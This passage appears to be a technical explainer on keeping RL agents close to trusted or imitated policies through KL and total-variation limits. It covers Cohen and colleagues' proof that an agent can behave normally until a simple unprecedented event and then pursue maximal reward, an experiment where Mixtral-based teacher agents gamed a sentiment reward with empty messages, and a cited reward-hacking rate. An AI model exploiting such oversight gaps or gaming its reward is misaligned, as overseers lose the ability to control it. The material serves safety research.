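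Making the KL small in the other direction, from the imitator to the trusted policy, isn't enough to keep the KL from the new policy to the trusted policy small. Suppose the trusted policy takes a dangerous action once in ten billion decisions, the imitator once in a thousand and the new policy once in a hundred. The KL is 0.014 nats from the new policy to the imitator and 0.015 from the imitator to the trusted policy, but 0.174 from the new policy to the trusted policy, about six times the sum of the other two.

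Normal distributions are an exception. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2026) proves that if the KL from the first of three normal distributions to the second is a small number a, and the KL from the second to the third is a small number b, then the KL from the first to the third is at most about (√a + √b)², in any number of dimensions. For example, if the first two KLs are 0.01, the third is at most about 0.04. This can help with robots whose actions follow normal distributions, but Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that references learned from demonstrations can make KL-regularized training slow and unstable.

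### What total variation still guarantees

Total variation obeys the triangle inequality:

TV(new, trusted) ≤ TV(new, imitator) + TV(imitator, trusted).

For any event, the change in probability from the trusted policy to the new one is the change from trusted to imitator plus the change from imitator to new, and neither part can exceed its TV. TV is also symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality works with the KLs we have. If outcomes have a range R,

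outcome loss ≤ R × (√(KL from new to imitator/2) + √(KL from trusted to imitator/2)).

In the one-way street example, this limits the loss to 7% of the range. The actual TV is 0.01, so the loss can't exceed 1%. If the new policy also moves 0.02 nats away from the imitator, the 7% limit rises to 17%. The infinite KL doesn't affect these limits.

For whole runs, the Hellinger distance can give a tighter limit. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so the square root of S (from Foster and colleagues' bounds) between the trusted and new policies is at most the sum of the square roots of S between the trusted policy and the reference and between the reference and the new policy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) describes imitation learning as essentially equivalent, in the worst case, to learning the trusted policy's distribution over runs in this distance. If the trusted policy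 is deterministic and S is 0.01 on each side of the reference, S between the trusted and new policies is at most 0.04, and the loss is at most 4% of the range.

Tightening the limit around the imitator reduces only the part of these bounds that comes from the new policy's divergence from the imitator. The imitator's own error remains, and a TV distance of 0.01 between the imitator and the trusted policy still allows a disaster in 1% of runs.

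### Simple behaviour in new situations

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an imitator that reasons perfectly from its data. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable model of the trusted policy. A model whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n). The imitator then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of the models' predictions.

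Suppose it never snows in the recordings. One of the models predicts that the couriers drive normally until the first snow and then do whatever earns the most reward. Its predictions for the recordings are the same as the ordinary model's, so it has less weight only because its program is longer. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, it has about a millionth of the ordinary model's weight. A new policy that behaves this way after the first snow has a KL from the imitator of at most 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, for the rest of the run.

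In the general statement, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program for x. U is the agent's utility function, with values between 0 and 1, and E is an event that has just happened for the first time. For any target v below the highest achievable expected utility, there is a policy that exceeds v and satisfies

KL from new to imitator < ln 2 × (K(U) + K(E) + K(v × P) + d).

P is the probability that the Bayesian model gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for planning and for Bayes' rule. (The paper divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser but still valid limit.)

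The proof modifies every model in the mixture in the same way as in the snow example. Let n be the sum in brackets. The modified models together have at least 2^(−n) of the total weight, so the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−n) times its probability under the near-optimal policy. The density ratio is therefore at most 2^n, and the KL is at most n × ln 2. Because the ratio is capped, a Rényi divergence of any order, with the same limit in nats, wouldn't exclude this policy either.

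The formula includes neither the trusted policy's own probability of behaving this way, which may be zero, nor the length of the remaining run. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, "the millionth junction" is a short description of something that a courier who has passed 700,000 junctions has never experienced. The new policy can also copy the imitator until such an event, which keeps the KL at zero, and then use its whole KL budget.

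The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly.
- The agent has one continuous run without resets, and a simple unprecedented event occurs in it.
- The limit on the total KL is large enough to cover the sum in the formula.
- The utility function has a short program, and the agent can find the near-optimal policy. The theorem measures expected utility with the Bayesian model's predictions, not in the true environment.
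- Near-maximal utility is harmful. The theorem doesn't prove this, and Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that optimising an imperfect reward very strongly tends to end badly.

The constant d makes it hard to apply the theorem to a particular budget. Twenty nats is only about 29 bits, and a planning program probably takes many more, so the theorem doesn't show that a budget of 20 nats is unsafe. The theorem is more worrying for per-decision limits, since 0.001 nats at each of a million decisions adds up to 1,000 nats, or about 1,440 bits.

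### Why a TV limit can be worse

Cohen and colleagues also argue that limiting TV instead of KL would be worse, even with the trusted policy itself as the reference. They prove that the best policy under a TV limit raises the probability of an action only if that action is optimal for the utility function. If it raised the probability of any other action, moving some of that increase to an optimal action would raise the expected utility without increasing the TV.

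This change is unsuitable when the designer fears optimal behaviour. With a TV limit of 0.01 over whole runs, the agent can follow the trusted policy in 99% of runs and pursue maximum reward without restraint in the others. A finite KL from a perfect reference at least rules out anything the reference never does. The R × TV bound still holds, but it offers little reassurance if the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

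### The silent teacher

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in conversations that each lasted 256 tokens. The unmodified Mixtral model played the student and also served as the reference. A small sentiment model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward.

A fixed KL penalty per token didn't work well. Either the agent found a high-scoring strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a policy network that kept each conversation's total KL within a set budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

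The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply, which the sentiment model scores as neutral, at 0.5. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget on the first few empty messages. After that, empty messages fitted the pattern of the conversation, so the reference model made them likely and sending more used very little of the budget. The 10-nat agents managed to send empty messages only part of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of cases and to that of the 10-nat agents in 85%.

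Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20, so the lower KL per token didn't make the agents behave more like the reference.

The experiment shows that a real language model can give a simple, odd behaviour enough probability for training to exploit. It gives less evidence about the gap between the imitator and the people it imitates. The researchers reason that a teacher who always says nothing would be within 10 nats of the human data only if at least one in 22,000 human conversations (e^10 is about 22,000) had a silent teacher, which they find implausible. But nobody measured that frequency, and the 10-nat agents weren't always silent. Budgets of 10 and 20 nats are also far above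 the 2 nats at which Pinsker's inequality stops giving a useful limit, so a perfect reference might not have prevented a similar failure.

Smaller budgets can also prevent useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model that learned to exploit the program grading its answers, with a reward-hacking rate of 49.8% in one setting. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the reward hacking, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

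The conference version of *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as trained with KL regularisation towards a predictive model. That is no longer accurate, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent models whose developers left out the KL penalty.

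### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a remedy for settings where nothing ever resets. Its imitator underestimates every action's probability. The imitator keeps a set of credible models, each with a weight of at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as likely. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any credible model gives. These minimums usually add to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

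| Credible model | Main road | Shortcut | Wrong way | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| B | 85% | 14% | 1% | – |
| C | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| Imitator | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If the credible set of models includes the true trusted policy, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. The ratio imitator/trusted is then at most 1, so the extra term in our formula can't be positive. Any limit on the KL from the new policy to this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit around the trusted policy. The trusted policy stays in the credible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this probability at least 99%.

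The imitator asks for help less and less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is at most

actions × (24/w + 12)/α³.

In their toy simulation, the imitator replaces an employee who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. There are 531,441 candidate models, α is 10^(−14), and a run has 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which need a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or for roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to explain this good result.

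The guarantee requires the true policy to be among the candidate models, and the designer must estimate w to choose α. No one knows how to approximate the remedy well for large models, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest approximating the credible set with several trained models, but are reluctant to rely on this where catastrophes are possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility. If the credible models disagree completely, every policy that always acts has an infinite KL, so the new policy must be able to stop and ask.

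Keeping an agent's behavior close to human behavior also limits what the agent can achieve. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan stops working once we want an AI to do something its demonstrator couldn't. A person might approve of a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it were unlike anything that person would do. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman but not catastrophic.

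Later papers propose related methods that are more practical. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) draws an output from one of several models and is likely to accept it only if enough of the models give it a similar probability. After a set number of rejections, it abstains. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several models on separate parts of a set of human preferences, take the lowest adjusted probability for each answer, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. They prove a performance guarantee for finite sets of prompts and answers, without needing the policy that generated the data. But the rescaled probabilities can exceed the trusted policy's, so the KL guarantee doesn't carry over.

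Other proposals drop the KL limit but keep the requests for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor even when some errors are irreparable, if the mentor's advice carries over to similar states. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address the simple unprecedented events. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers a large negative reward possible, so after a long period of high rewards, it expects an unfamiliar plan to offer little gain and risk a huge loss. When the predicted value falls too low, a mentor takes over. They prove that the agent's own optimising policy is never the first to trigger a sufficiently simple event, and that mentors act less and less often. This agent is also an idealisation that no computer can run exactly, and its safety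 depends on safe mentors.

### Baselines estimated from counts

In finite problems with many separate runs, an ordinary estimate of the trusted policy is enough for a guarantee. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove this for SPIBB and similar methods in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*. They estimate an action's probability as the share of visits to the state in which the trusted policy took that action, and they give all actions equal probability in states with no visits.

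Suppose a method guarantees a loss of at most z when it knows the baseline, with a failure probability of at most d. With the estimated baseline and N recorded runs, the loss relative to the true baseline is at most

z + 2Rmax/(1 − g) × √((3 × states × actions + 4 ln(1/c))/(2N)),

with probability at least 1 − d − 2c, where the designer chooses c. In the earlier example with 25 states, 4 actions and returns between −1 and 1, setting c to 0.025 and N to about 63,000 keeps the added loss below 0.1. That is a small requirement next to the 33 million visits per state-action pair that SPIBB's own theorem needed.

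The proof compares the new policy with the estimated baseline, and then the estimated baseline with the true one. The first comparison applies SPIBB's guarantee as if the estimated baseline had collected the data. This step is plausible but informal, because the baseline was estimated from the same data. The second comparison uses the triangle inequality to relate both baselines' visitation distributions to the recorded data.

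The researchers repeated the test on a simulated helicopter with continuous states, where the theorem doesn't apply. They trained a neural network to imitate the baseline and used 1,000 datasets of each size. The true baseline's average return was 2.27.

| Method | Average return, 3,000 steps | Better than baseline | Average return, 10,000 steps | Better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
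| SPIBB with true baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB with imitator | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft version with imitator | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |

SPIBB made up for the imitator's weakness with 10,000 steps of data, but with 3,000 it barely matched the true baseline on average.

Bounded rewards explain much of the difference between this result and Cohen and colleagues' theorem. When rewards are bounded, an estimate that makes a rare mistake slightly too likely lowers the average return only slightly. Cohen and colleagues consider outcomes so bad that even a small probability of them is unacceptable, and the triangle inequality for TV doesn't help in that case.

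Repeated runs over a finite set of states also improve the estimate in the states the baseline regularly visits. As N grows, the states missing from the data become a negligible part of the baseline's runs, and the added loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But in a single run without resets, new situations keep arising, and the Bayesian imitator's predictions about them improve very slowly.

The two kinds of imitator also treat unseen actions differently. If a state appears in the data but the baseline never took a particular action there, the count-based estimate gives that action zero probability. SPIBB treats the action as uncertain and copies the zero, so the new policy can't take it. A Bayesian imitator gives the action some probability, and a KL limit allows the new policy to multiply it.
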